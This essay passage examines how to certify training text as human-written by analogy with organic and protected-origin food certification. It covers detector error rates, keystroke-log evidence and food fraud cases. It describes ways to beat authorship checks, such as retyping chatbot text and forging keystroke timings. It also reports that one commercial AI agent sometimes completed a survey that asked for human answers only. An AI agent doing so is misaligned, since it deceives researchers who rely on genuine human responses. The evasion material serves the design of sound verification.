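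If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human documents, 299 documents from an entirely human lot would produce about three flags, with a 95% chance of at least one. A certifier who refused every lot with a flag would then refuse almost every honest supplier. Detector companies report false positive rates near one in 10,000, and at that rate an honest lot would pass without a flag 97% of the time. But the 200 human texts that Allaham and Diakopoulos tested are too few to confirm such a low figure, since even a rate of 1.5% would produce no errors about one time in twenty. Certifiers could measure the rate properly on tens of thousands of old documents, as Visokay and colleagues did with a stronger commercial detector on web pages.

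The sample also has to be random, and the certifier has to draw it. USDA's buyers chose products in the shops by their own judgement, so the department warned against applying the 96% figure to organic food in general. A supplier who picks the documents could pick the good ones. The supplier should deposit the root hash of the whole lot before the certifier chooses any numbers, so that the supplier cannot swap documents afterwards.

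Text samples, unlike peppers, do not spoil, so a certifier can store the 299 documents, or the whole lot, and test them again in three years with a better detector. If the lot then fails, buyers will need to know. According to the National Organic Standards Board, US organic rules do not require anyone to tell buyers that a product they already have has failed a test. Most of the businesses and groups that commented on such a requirement supported it, at least for serious violations. A data scheme could include one from the start, because a developer who learns that a lot is bad can still leave it out of its next model.

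### The human writing that filters throw away

A filter with a 1% false positive rate would discard 7.6 billion tokens of human writing from a trillion-token crawl that is 24% AI text. A developer would hardly notice this loss if it were spread evenly across all kinds of writing, but false positives are often concentrated in particular kinds. For example, a developer who filtered with Visokay and colleagues' main detector would lose more than a quarter of the human writing on bilingual pages.

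Karr and colleagues warn that detectors may also penalize formal writing. In their study, Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of those in chemistry. Across all the recent abstracts and their AI versions, texts with long words and a formal academic vocabulary scored higher. But Pangram flagged none of the study's 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when theologians also wrote formally. Many of the recent flags are therefore probably right, though people may also have begun to write more like chatbots.

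The risk is greatest where a collection is already nearly clean. In an archive of 100,000 documents of which only 100 are AI text, the same filter would remove 97 of those and 999 human ones, so 91% of the discarded documents would be human. The AI share would fall from 0.1% to about 0.003%, but no experiment suggests that this difference would affect a model. Checking a random sample to confirm that such an archive is clean makes more sense than filtering it.

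Where a developer needs to filter, a certifier could reduce the losses by using text from before 2022 to set a separate threshold for each language and kind of writing. It could also hold flagged documents back instead of deleting them, and let the supplier defend them. Karr and colleagues recommend this approach for students, treating a detector's score as weak evidence to be weighed alongside drafts, revision histories, the author's own account and any disclosed AI use.

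## Inspecting the producer: watching how text and media are made

Process evidence, such as drafts, revision histories and an author's own account, records how someone made a work. It matters most for new text, because a recent date can't rule out AI and a rewriting tool can get AI text past a detector. Organic certification relies on such evidence far more than on laboratory tests. Certifiers visit every farm each year but test samples from only a small share.

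### The yearly visit and the surprise visit

An annual inspection starts with the plan the farm has filed. The inspector walks the fields and their edges, where a neighbour's spray might drift in, then opens the storeroom and reads the labels on the sacks and drums. Receipts for seed and fertiliser should match the plan. The inspector also interviews the farmer, follows a crop through the records from field to sale, adds up the quantities, and discusses any problems before leaving.

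Inspecting farms works because farming needs equipment and supplies that are hard to hide. A farmer who sprays a banned herbicide needs a sprayer, the herbicide and a supplier. But the farmer usually knows when the inspector is coming and can move the herbicide off the farm. USDA therefore requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to at least 5% of the operations they certify each year. The inspector may come at any time of year, with at most four hours' notice if safety or access requires it, and may limit the visit to one barn or one set of records. A farmer who refuses entry breaks the rules. Certifiers may not accept farms in regions where they can't make unannounced visits.

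The 5% figure reflects existing practice. Some commenters on the rule wanted a higher one, but USDA replied that most certifiers already made visits at about the 5% rate and that nobody had supplied data to justify raising it. If certifiers chose farms at random, a farm would have a 70% chance (0.95^7) of getting no surprise visit in seven years, which is about how long Randy Constant's grain fraud lasted.

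Certifiers do better when they choose which farms to visit according to risk. A certifier with 1,000 farms has to make 50 surprise visits a year. If it spends 30 of them on the 100 riskiest farms, each of those farms has only an 8% chance of going seven years without a surprise visit. The other 900 farms get 20 visits, and each has an 85% chance of going that long without one. Some visits should stay random so that no farm can be sure it won't be visited. For a data supplier, the warning signs would include sudden growth, many new writers and pay by the item.

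### Records that a writer could keep

A surprise visit to a writer would reveal much less, because the writer could have closed a chatbot tab a moment earlier. The evidence therefore has to come from records made during the work. Thibault and Sorokin (2024), in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments*, point out that nobody can extract keystroke data from a finished document. Thibault's company makes tools for collecting this data, but the point still holds, so a supplier has to start keeping records before it applies for a certificate.

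| Evidence | What it records | What it proves | What a cheat has to fake | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and revision history | Saved versions and their times | The text changed over time | A believable series of drafts | Abandoned ideas, names of sources |
| Keystroke log | Each key press and its timing | The text went in key by key, at this pace | Natural pauses and corrections | Typing rhythm, deleted words |
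| Signed-in editor | Account, device and pasted text | The text came through this account | The account holder's presence, with a borrowed login | Working hours and habits |
| Supervised writing room | The person, the screen and the desk | This person wrote it without visible help | Unaided work, with a hidden phone or earpiece | Constant observation |
| Recorded interview or speech | Voice and perhaps face | Someone spoke these words | Spontaneous talk, or the voice itself | Voice, face and whatever the person reveals |
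| Live questioning | Answers about the work | The person knows the work | Familiarity, by studying the model's text | Time, stress and private reasons for choices |
| Proof of personhood | An identity check or body scan | One real person opened the account | An identity, usually by paying for someone else's | Identity documents or biometric data |

Draft histories are the easiest of these to forge, because anyone can ask a chatbot for an outline, a clumsy first draft and two revisions. A certifier can make this harder by having the editor send a fingerprint of each draft to a timestamping service during the work. A cheat would then have to produce the drafts at a believable pace over several days instead of inventing them the night before an inspection.

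Live questioning is good at exposing people who have never read what they submitted. An inspector might ask the consultant from the earlier examples why the article compares two cities' water prices, or what the first draft said. But someone who had carefully read a chatbot's article could answer too. Someone who came up with every idea but let a model write the sentences would answer truthfully and well, yet the article would not count as human-origin text because a model chose the wording.

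A more useful interview would include some writing. The inspector could give a remote writer a few hours' notice, then watch by video as they write 500 words on a topic they have not seen. A cheat can write honestly for an hour, so one session does not prove how last month's work was written, but the inspector can compare it with the writer's usual output. If someone who usually submits 1,500 polished words a day manages only 150 rough ones in an hour on camera, the inspector has reason to look through the earlier submissions. Nerves and an unfamiliar task also slow people down, so a poor session should lead to a second one before any penalty.

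Making images and music leaves working files, such as an illustrator's layered file, a photographer's other frames from the same shoot, or a band's unused takes. These are harder to fake than a written draft because each has to match the finished work in detail. But an illustrator can trace an AI-generated picture by hand, and the file will then contain real brushstrokes in a believable order.

### Copying from a second screen

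Writers can do the same thing with text by using a phone to ask a chatbot for an article, then typing it by hand into the approved editor. The account is genuine, the keystrokes are real and the log contains no pasted text. At 50 words a minute, copying 1,000 words takes 20 minutes, while writing them may take most of a day.

Copying a text produces different keystrokes from composing one. For *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write argumentative essays, and later hired others to copy out 500 of the better ones. On average, the original writers went back to insert text 33 times and deleted about 115 words, while the copyists went back 4 times and deleted 17 words. A classifier that used 65 measurements of this kind correctly identified 297 of 300 test essays as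 composed or copied.

Some of the few mistakes involved writers who made almost no corrections and whose essays had no spelling or grammar errors. They may have planned unusually well or copied the text from an early AI model. The 99% figure also comes from an easy case, because the copyists were told to copy word for word and had no reason to hide it. Crossley and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared short emails with copies of a fable and reached 78%.

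Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, tested whether software could use keystrokes to recognise reworded AI text as well as retyped AI text. They supervised 69 Korean university students, who wrote some answers unaided, retyped some of ChatGPT's answers and reworded others as they typed. The software recognised 94% to 100% of the retyped answers, 71% to 87% of the reworded ones and 83% to 95% of the unaided ones, depending on the classifier and the measurements it used. Eighteen Korean speakers who saw only the finished answers recognised 49%, 42% and 69% respectively.

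Even the best of these classifiers would wrongly flag many documents if most writers were honest. It correctly classified every retyped answer and about 95% of the honest ones. In a batch of 1,000 documents, 50 of them retyped from a chatbot, it would flag all 50 along with about 46 honest ones. A certifier could still use it to choose which writers to question, or to estimate the share of copied work in a batch by correcting for its known error rates.

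Those errors may change with the task. Roh and colleagues found that classifiers based on the timing of individual keys fell below 72% accuracy when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, or the reverse. Classifiers based on longer pauses and bursts of typing were 81% to 87% accurate.

*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) scored classifiers out of 100 on a measure that balances missed copying against false flags. One classifier scored 91 on retyped ChatGPT answers after training on similar ones. It scored 72 on a mixture of retyped and reworded answers after training only on two older collections of typing. Software that flagged every text as copied would score 67 on a set in which half the texts were copied, so the classifier had learned little that applied to a new setting.

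Honest writers can also look like copyists. *Detecting contract cheating using learning analytics* (2019) describes an experiment in which 62 people wrote an essay, copied out their own essay and copied out someone else's. Typing patterns distinguished composing from both kinds of copying. A novelist who drafts in a notebook and then types up the pages would therefore look like someone copying another person's work. Inspectors should ask about such habits in advance and look at the notebook.

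### Forged typing

A cheat with some technical skill can forge a typing record without typing the text. Mehta and colleagues wrote a program that took samples of typing and generated false timings for a new text, with backspaces added. Two of their three classifiers classified more than 93% of the forgeries as genuine. The third, a neural network that processes keystrokes in sequence, caught them all, and so did the other two after training on examples of the forgeries. But the researchers tested only forgeries from their own program, and a real forger would keep changing the method.

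In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026), who works for the company Writerslogic, looks for a signal that is harder to forge. People who are composing tend to pause longer before difficult words and phrases, while copyists mostly type at a steady speed. The correlation between pause length and text difficulty is typically 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. In a test on 4,971 writers, a classifier that combined a version of this correlation with six other measurements had an 83% chance of ranking a genuine session above a faked one.

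Condrey argues that a forger would have to reproduce the writer's thinking in real time. That seems too optimistic. If software can calculate which words are difficult and check for pauses there, a forger's software can make the same calculation and insert the pauses. A certifier would get more security from controlling the computer, for example by supplying a locked machine that accepts only its own keyboard. This stops a program from typing, but it doesn't stop a person from retyping AI text from a phone.

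### How often paid contributors use AI

In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task. Later measurements vary far more, depending on where the buyer recruits workers.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a paid survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what 250 participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone pasted text into every open question, copied a question and pasted in a substantial answer from elsewhere, or admitted using AI. In the basic five-minute version, 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, met at least one of these criteria, compared with 84% on Mechanical Turk. Both groups lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98% for earlier work, so a high approval rate did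 not rule out AI use.

None of the 150 Prolific participants reported using AI, including the five whose logs suggested they had. Five is a small number, and the researchers couldn't confirm that those participants had used AI, but the result is a reason to be wary of schemes that rely on self-declaration. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used AI for open-ended questions. People may be more willing to admit using AI in general than to admit using it on the task they are doing.

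The basic survey didn't forbid AI. In another version on Prolific, Xu and Malkin explained that they needed real people's opinions and asked participants to agree not to use AI. Suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none. With such small groups the drop could be chance, and none in 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Still, the request takes almost no effort. Doubling the survey's length did not increase AI use.

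Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk had mixed results. The researchers estimated that more than a quarter of participants still used AI. Another 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. About 14% sent no keystroke data, probably because they had disabled the logging code. A data supplier should treat a missing log as a reason to inspect, since honest writers rarely need to disable logging.

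This method would miss anyone who retyped an AI's answer. Xu and Malkin doubt that people do so, because it wouldn't save time on a short survey. But the suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes and the others six. That gap could be chance, but it hardly suggests that people used AI to save time. If they use it to avoid thinking, they may still be willing to retype its answers. On longer writing jobs, retyping would also save time.

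Some people might have an AI agent do the whole job. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to fill in a survey. When the survey asked for human answers only, Google's and Anthropic's agents refused every time, and Perplexity's completed 7 of 30 attempts. Anthropic's agent could enter text even where the page blocked pasting, because it simulated typing, but the lack of normal keyboard signals would expose it. A certifier shouldn't count on refusals, since a cheat can choose another agent or run an open model.

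Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who may be better at noticing. Warnings were the most common precaution. Of the 44, 57% removed the suspect answers, but 14% included some without special treatment. Of the 100, 38 wanted to train machine-learning models, so some suspect answers may already be in training sets.

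These figures come from surveys and academic crowdwork. Contractors who write sample answers for AI developers may earn more and work for longer, so they would have more to lose if caught using a chatbot. But their tasks may also be longer, so a chatbot would save them more effort. Neither study measured which effect is stronger, so a certifier should measure the rate of chatbot use at each supplier.

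### One person behind each account

On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin also found that 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses. This may mean that groups were working together or that one person held several accounts. A supplier that limits each writer's output needs to know that no writer has more than one account.

A common check compares an identity document with a live video of the applicant. Some projects go further, such as World, which scans people's irises and gives each person one credential. The credential can show that its holder is a unique human without revealing their name. A shared register of such credentials would let certifiers notice a freelancer who had signed up with several suppliers. These checks prove only that a real person opened the account. That person can then rent it out or copy from a chatbot.

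Typing patterns could help detect a rented account. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) describes a study that compared 3,110 pairs of essays, each by one person who took a test twice, with 3,110 pairs by different people. Some typing habits were highly correlated between one person's two essays, so software could flag an account when its typing suddenly changes.

### What the contributor gives up

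The same property makes keystroke logs sensitive. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which 100 keystrokes were enough to pick a person out of 1,000. A supplier that keeps full logs holds something close to a fingerprint for each writer, along with every sentence the writer deleted. Timing also changes with stress and tiredness. Condrey proposes rounding all times down to a multiple of 5 milliseconds, which should blur the rhythm of individual keys but barely change pauses of a second or more. Condrey modelled how much privacy this would gain but did not measure it.

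A developer could also train a model on the logs to imitate how people compose, and a thief could use them to forge more convincing typing. Contracts should therefore ban any use except certification and set a date for deleting the logs. An inspector could read them on the supplier's own machines and take away only the results.

Some people would fail keystroke checks through no fault of their own. Condrey lists second-language writers, who pause to find words; people with motor impairments; blind writers who use screen readers; and people who dictate, which leaves no keystrokes at first. A scheme that accepted only keystroke logs would exclude these writers from paid work and their language from the data. They need another way to qualify, such as recorded dictation or a supervised session.

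Monitoring also affects people who pass the checks. Roh and colleagues describe a programming course that made students submit keystroke logs with their code. The students said they felt less tempted to plagiarise, and plagiarism fell slightly, but some reported more anxiety and worries about privacy. McGurk and Khachaturov want verification to be portable and to protect workers' bargaining power. A writer who has passed two years of checks should be able to take that record to another employer, because if the supplier owns it, anyone who leaves has to earn trust again.

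### Where inspection would work

Unscripted recorded speech is the easiest material to certify, because two people who interrupt and answer each other in a room, with an inspector free to attend, cannot easily copy from a screen. The certifier needs to keep the audio, because transcription software that tidies sentences may change the wording.

Court hearings come close to this ideal. A witness answers questions in front of a judge, opposing lawyers and often the public, and an official keeps the record. Lawyers write their filings in private and may use AI, so a certificate should cover testimony and exclude filings and prepared statements. Some public testimony is still unsuitable for training because it can expose victims and family disputes.

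Contracted writers are the next best case because they can agree to inspection before they start. If they work in a supervised room without their phones, a certifier could be confident that a person wrote nearly every document. For people who work at home, a signed-in editor, short sessions on video and risk-based checks would stop careless cheating, but would not reliably stop a patient person who rewords a chatbot's answers while typing. Home-written text should therefore not get a certificate with a near-zero tolerance for AI text.

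Newsrooms are harder to inspect. An inspector can match an article to the reporter's notes, interview recordings and phone records, and the editing system usually stores earlier versions. These records are good evidence that someone reported the story, but they don't prove that a person wrote it, because a reporter can give real notes to a chatbot. The inspector would also have to check the paper's AI accounts and question a sample of reporters about particular sentences. Together, these checks might support a 5% tolerance at a paper with good records.

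Few kinds of writing are supervised as closely as exams, but students cannot freely refuse an exam, and many of them are children. A certifier should accept exam scripts only with separate consent, which the school should request after it has released the marks. Homework is no easier to observe than freelance work done at home, and a novelist who works alone for three years can offer little evidence beyond drafts and an interview. The book's certificate should list that evidence so that buyers do not mistake the book for supervised work.

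## How often certified goods turn out to be false

Certifiers will sometimes approve chatbot text as human work, however carefully they inspect it. Food is the best guide to how often this might happen, because inspectors have checked organic and protected-origin products for decades. But nobody has directly measured how much food is falsely certified. Published figures range from 2% to 63%, mainly because they measure different things.

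### Where the 2% estimate came from

Before tightening its organic rules in 2023, USDA had to estimate how much fraud the changes would prevent. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Proposed Regulatory Flexibility Threshold Assessment and Certification*, written for the draft rule, assumes that some form of fraud affects 2% of organic products sold in the United States. Buyers paid about $5.4 billion a year in organic premiums, including $1.47 billion on imports, so USDA put the cost of fraud at 2% of the total, or about $109 million a year. It counted only the premium because buyers of falsely labelled products, such as corn, still receive the product.

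The 2% came from two studies by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD estimated that counterfeit and pirated goods made up 2.5% of world imports in the first study and up to 3.3% of world trade in the second, which put the figure for food at 1.6%. But these studies cover goods such as handbags with a copied logo. Selling ordinary corn under a genuine organic certificate is a different crime, and a customs officer is much less likely to notice it.

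USDA also cited higher estimates without adopting them. One put fraud at nearly 10% of all food sold commercially, and another, from a Greek newspaper in 1998, put it at 15% to 40% of organic produce in southern EU countries. At a 10% fraud rate, the lost premium would be about $540 million a year. The 2% figure and USDA's forecast that the new rules would halve the fraud are therefore working assumptions for a cost-benefit calculation.

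### What happened in India

Until 2021 USDA let an Indian government agency accredit the certifiers who issued USDA organic certificates in India. USDA ended the arrangement because its audits repeatedly found the Indian system inadequate, and it gave farms and businesses 18 months to get a new certificate from a certifier that USDA had accredited directly. The number of Indian operations with certificates fell 63%, from 4,023 before the change to 1,471 afterwards.

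USDA wrote that the drop "may indicate" how much rule-breaking had gone on, both accidental and fraudulent. It cannot show how many operations were cheating. Some honest farms probably left because the new certificate cost too much, they couldn't find a certifier in time, or they sold little to the United States. If one in ten of the 2,552 operations that disappeared had been cheating, those cheating operations would have made up about 6% of the original total.

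The 63% figure also counts operations, not goods, so a small spice farm weighs as much as a large exporter. The average value of organic imports from India fell by about 39%, from $15.6 million to $9.4 million a quarter, and even that could partly reflect prices or honest exporters who left. The 63% is therefore only a hint of how common false certification could have been. The 60% of certified operations lost in the Black Sea region has the same limitation, although yield comparisons there at least pointed to particular farms.

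### Copied names and reported cases

The usual figure for protected names comes from the EU intellectual property office's *Infringement of Protected Geographical Indications for Wine, Spirits, Agricultural Products and Foodstuffs* (2016), which estimated that infringing products made up about 9% of the EU market for these goods. Most of the infringing products had never been through certification. According to oriGIn, an association of producer groups, 42% of the infringements imitated or evoked a protected name and 38% gave misleading information about origin.

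The remaining 21% of infringements involved the protected products themselves, for example because they didn't follow their own specification. Some were the fault of shops that sliced or packaged the food incorrectly. If this 21% were of average value, it would equal about 2% of the market. The 2% is more relevant to a data buyer than the 9%, because a buyer who checks a public register can avoid sellers who merely copy the badge. Its match with USDA's assumption is a coincidence. EU seizure figures can't update the estimate, because the European Commission's *European Union detains 112 million counterfeit items worth €3.8 billion in 2024* (2025) covers all kinds of goods and counts only what officials caught.

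Counts of known cases have a similar limitation. Van Ruth and Nielen (2022), in *Evaluation and deconstruction of fraud incidents, vulnerabilities, and social networks*, found 201 reports of organic fraud in the largest food fraud database for 2004 to mid-2021. There were about twelve a year in the last decade, with no clear trend. They warn that much fraud goes unreported. Most cases involved whole, unprocessed plant products, and they suggest this may be the only kind of organic fraud that laboratories can detect. A database of false human-origin claims would probably contain mostly unedited chatbot text for the same reason.

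USDA received 755 complaints about organic products in 2025, but a complaint isn't proof of fraud. Many concern uncertified businesses that use the word "organic". A few cases show more about how a certified seller escapes detection.

### The grain seller with too few acres

Randy Constant farmed certified organic land in Missouri and Nebraska and sold grain through a brokerage in Iowa, telling customers it came from his certified fields. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, some of it came from other farmers, some came from certified fields sprayed with unauthorised chemicals, and some was organic grain mixed with ordinary grain. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the scheme involved at least $142 million in sales from 2010 to 2017, and most of the loss came from grain he bought from other farmers.

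A warning had come in 2007, when a laboratory found genetically modified beans, which organic rules ban, in a railcar of Constant's soybeans that a processor had bought. Roseboro (2020), in *Major newspaper cites Organic & Non-GMO Report as first media outlet*, reports that one sample was 20% genetically modified. The processor lost $100,000, Constant denied wrongdoing, and an investigation by Nevada's state certifier produced no result.

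A newspaper investigation found that Constant learned from this close call and never again tried to sell genetically modified grain as organic (*Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history*, Associated Press, 2020). Ordinary grain that isn't genetically modified passes the genetic test, and pesticide tests were rare. The investigation also found that the fraud went back to 2006 or 2007.

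Constant's certifier approved him for more than a decade. One inspector, who already knew him, travelled hundreds of miles with him to see his fields in 2007 or 2008 and found nothing wrong. She told the newspaper that she had not been lenient. Field visits could not reveal grain grown elsewhere. The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019) notes that inspectors usually gave days or weeks of notice. A food fraud researcher told The Counter that Constant also mixed in some real organic grain to mislead inspectors, which is known as salting.

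A competitor exposed him by reporting that he was selling too much grain at too low a price. Federal agents searched his house in June 2017, and the records showed that he didn't have enough organic land to grow what he sold.

The quantity check should have caught the fraud much earlier, but it works only if the inspector sees all the accounts. A former partner came to suspect that in 2006 their joint company had recorded only about a third of what Constant was selling as organic, and that the rest went through another company. A data certifier would likewise need the accounts of every company a supplier's owners control. It should also take tips from competitors seriously, especially about prices. If honest suppliers pay writers 7 cents a word, the certifier should ask how another supplier can sell finished text for 3 cents a word.

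### The broker who changed companies

Pfankuch, a reporter at South Dakota News Watch, uses the court file to describe how Kent Duane Anderson, a broker in South Dakota, bought ordinary grain and sold it as organic. To get organic certificates for his companies, Anderson recruited his sister-in-law and a college friend as "figurehead executives". An employee stored some of the grain on a farm in North Dakota until Anderson had relabelled it as organic in the shipping papers.

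From October 2012 to December 2017, his companies bought about $46 million of ordinary grain and resold it for about $71 million. Less than 3% of the grain they bought was organic.

In this case, the people responsible carried on through new, uncertified brokerage firms after USDA revoked their certificates. The certifiers had failed to find out who really ran the companies. The court papers don't show how investigators caught Anderson, though prosecutors documented many wire transfers and bank transactions.

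The 2023 rule, which closed that gap for most brokers, also makes clear that USDA can act against people "responsibly connected" to a violator. A data broker could change its name even more easily than a grain broker, since it needs no trucks or silos. A register of data suppliers should therefore list the owners and managers, check their identities, and apply any revocation to them personally.

Constant and Anderson were both in business in 2016, and prosecutors allege that the Minnesota farmer charged in 2022 was too. Constant sold more than $19 million of grain that year, Anderson averaged about $13.5 million a year, and the Minnesota farmer allegedly received about $6.5 million. The total is about $39 million, or roughly 5% of the $760 million that US farms earned from organic grain and oilseeds in 2016. The comparison is rough because it sets dealers' prices against farm prices, and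 it leaves out false imports. Still, these three sellers were enough to push the rate in this market well above 2%, and a survey of fraud cases known in 2016 would have missed them all.

### The ham from the wrong pigs

Parma and San Daniele hams are Italian PDO products whose rules cover the pig as well as the curing. According to Pig Business' *Grootschalige fraude*, Parma pigs must come from approved breeds and regions, live at least nine months and reach an average weight of 160 kilograms. The farmer must document all this.

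Some farmers instead used semen from Danish Duroc and Danish Large White boars, whose offspring grow faster. According to Cuneodice's *Prodotti Dop confezionati in violazione del disciplinare*, a Turin prosecutor's case covered tens of thousands of piglets intended for Parma, San Daniele and a third protected ham. About 200 people were under investigation across northern Italy. The longest sentence in Turin was a suspended term of 14 months.

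ANSA (2018) reported that a separate investigation into San Daniele ham ended with 103 suspects, including pig farmers, ham producers and inspectors from the San Daniele consortium. Authorities ordered the seizure of 270,000 hams worth about €27 million. Blitz Quotidiano's *Falsi prosciutti San Daniele Dop* adds that the suspects included managers and staff at a slaughterhouse. Being under investigation is not proof of guilt.

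Criminal investigators pursued the fraud after the counterfeit hams had passed certification. Giuseppe Caprotti (2022), on a personal website, quotes a report that the authorities suspended Parma's certifier for six months in 2018 because it missed almost a million counterfeit hams. They later suspended its replacement too. This second-hand account suggests that replacing the certifier did not solve the problem.

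The failed check, on breed, relied on documents from farmers who profited from faster-growing pigs. A claim of human authorship would likewise rest mostly on the supplier's own records. More paperwork won't help if the inspectors are also dishonest, so a certifier needs to rotate them and have someone else repeat a random sample of their visits.

### When cheating pays

A seller who cares only about money will cheat when

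(certified price − cost of the fake) × quantity > chance of being caught × penalty

By the newspaper investigation's estimate, Constant's grain was worth about half of what he charged, whereas generated text costs almost nothing to produce. The table compares two $100,000 orders, with text priced at 10 cents a word. Generating those million words would cost about $33, assuming a model price of $25 per million tokens.

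| | Organic grain | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the order | $100,000 | $100,000 for a million words |
| Cost of the fake | $50,000 | $33 |
| Gain from cheating | $50,000 | $99,967 |
| Penalty needed to deter if 5% of cheats are caught | $1 million | About $2 million |
| If the only penalty is a refund, cheating pays when the chance of being caught is below | 50% | 99.97% |

The last row matters most because a refund is the obvious remedy when a buyer finds AI text in an order. A seller who has to return the money loses only $33 and some time, so cheating would be profitable even if the buyer caught nearly everyone who did it.

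The difference grows with quantity. Constant's grain would have filled about 3,600 rail cars. At 10 cents a word, $142 million would buy 1.42 billion words. A model could write that much for less than $50,000, and the text would fit on a memory stick. The hard part would be finding buyers for so much text and inventing enough writers to account for it.

The formula assumes that a supplier can make the sale only by cheating. But an established supplier that pays writers 7 of every 10 cents it receives already earns 3 cents honestly, so cheating adds only about 7. Cheating also puts its future honest profits at risk, whereas a company set up last month has little to lose. A cheat may profit for years before being caught. If the chance of being caught is 10% a year, almost half of all frauds will last at least seven years.

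### Penalties in food

USDA usually aims first to bring a business back into compliance or remove it from the organic market. It can suspend or revoke a certificate, negotiate its surrender, send warnings, impose civil fines, publish forged certificates and refer cases to prosecutors. It recently worked with customs officers at the port of Long Beach to block more than 21 tons of pea protein. One shipment had no valid import certificate and another contained a prohibited substance. The exporter's certificate was then suspended. Customs officers can also seize goods that misuse or counterfeit the organic seal, which is a trademark.

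Prison sentences are rarer, and the newspaper investigation into Constant found that authorities had prosecuted only a few organic fraudsters. Constant was sentenced to 122 months, Anderson to 51 months, and three Nebraska farmers who supplied Constant to between 3 and 24 months. An Iowa farmer who hid his use of treated seed got 33 months for mail fraud and conspiracy to defraud the government, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*.

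Financial penalties can look larger than they are. The court ordered Constant to forfeit $128 million, which he almost certainly could not have paid. The Associated Press reported that Anderson had to pay $15.3 million in restitution, about the same as his net profit. Giving back the profit leaves a cheat no worse off than before the fraud, so any deterrence has to come from prison, extra fines or the loss of an honest business.

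Seizure hurts a ham producer because each ham is worth about €100 and requires a pig to produce. Seizure would do little harm to a text seller, who can generate another copy. A data scheme would have to rely more on money the seller has already put at risk.

### What would back a claim about text

Constant pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and Anderson to conspiracy to commit it and to money laundering. Wire fraud is a general US crime that covers lying for money electronically, so prosecutors could charge someone who knowingly sold chatbot text as human-written without a new law on human-origin labels. But they would have to prove that the seller intended to deceive. If contributors pasted in chatbot answers without the supplier's knowledge, the supplier would not be guilty of fraud, though it would still have delivered the wrong goods.

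The main protection would then be a contract warranty, a promise that the text meets the agreed definition. The supplier can be liable for breaking it even if the mistake was honest. Many commercial contracts limit a seller's liability to the fees paid, so the buyer could recover no more than the refund in the table. The buyer could ask for a larger sum in the contract, but courts in the United States and England can refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the harm or to the buyer's legitimate interest. The buyer could justify a larger sum by documenting the cost of finding and removing the bad text and retraining a model.

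A buyer could also hold back part of the price, say 30% for a year, until it has tested the lot again. If it caught the supplier cheating in that time, it could keep the money without a lawsuit, even if the supplier had disappeared. The contract should also state in advance which evidence counts, because a supplier will dispute any detector result that could be a false positive. Stored samples, draft records and a right to inspect the writers' accounts would give both sides better evidence.

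Consumer law would help developers less. It generally protects shoppers from misleading claims, so it might apply to a publisher that puts a false human-made badge on a novel. A developer buying a billion words is a business and would usually rely on its contract. A trademark suit like the one the Authors Guild's licence allows could stop a dishonest supplier from advertising with a certification mark but would not remove the text from a trained model.

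### A range for fraud in data

Certified training data is too new for anyone to have measured its fraud rate, so any figure has to be inferred. The estimate here is the share of words that would fail the definition of human-made because somebody cheated. It applies to newly written text from paid contributors, under a scheme with yearly inspections, quantity checks and random tests.

Suppliers and contributors can both cheat. Fraud rates in certified food suggest that supplier cheating would make roughly 2% to 5% of certified material false. The low end comes from the estimate for protected products and the high end from US organic grain in 2016. For contributors, the best comparison is the Prolific survey, where suspected AI use ranged from none, in a small group asked to avoid it, to 8%. A reasonable range for contributor cheating is 1% to 8%. Adding the two ranges gives 3% to 13%, or roughly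 3% to 15% given how crude the method is.

The true rate could be higher, because text fraud is more profitable than grain fraud and the surveys could not detect retyped answers. It could be lower if buyers deal mainly with established suppliers that have honest business to protect. The range excludes the 84% suspected of using AI on Mechanical Turk, because a certifier ought to refuse a supplier that recruits so carelessly. If a scheme relied on signed promises alone, a quarter of the text could easily be false. For old archives whose dates have been independently confirmed, the rate should be well below 1%.

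The range includes the 5% tolerance, so a buyer could not assume that a lot passes just because its supplier holds a certificate. Fraud would also be uneven across suppliers. A developer that buys equal amounts from 20 suppliers and has an overall fraud rate of 5% could have 19 clean collections and one written entirely by a chatbot.

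## What certification costs and who pays the auditor

Finding one bad supplier among twenty takes inspectors' time, and in organic food the producer chooses and pays the certifier. If a data scheme copied this, small suppliers might not be able to afford the fees, and certifiers might be lenient with the clients who pay them.

### What organic businesses pay

USDA estimated that its 2023 rule would require 1,985 American brokers, traders and similar businesses to get certified for the first time, at about $2,000 each. A trader would also spend 40 hours writing its first plan, then about 30 hours a year on records and updates. If the trader's time is valued at the $48 an hour that USDA assumes for certifiers' review staff, the first plan would cost $1,920, almost as much as the certification.

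Farms pay an annual fee that rises with their organic sales. The table uses the crop-farm rates of two non-profit certifiers, CCOF (*Certification Services Program Manual*, 2026) and Oregon Tilth (*Fee Schedule*, 2025).

| Organic sales | CCOF's annual fee | Oregon Tilth's annual fee | CCOF's fee as a share of sales |
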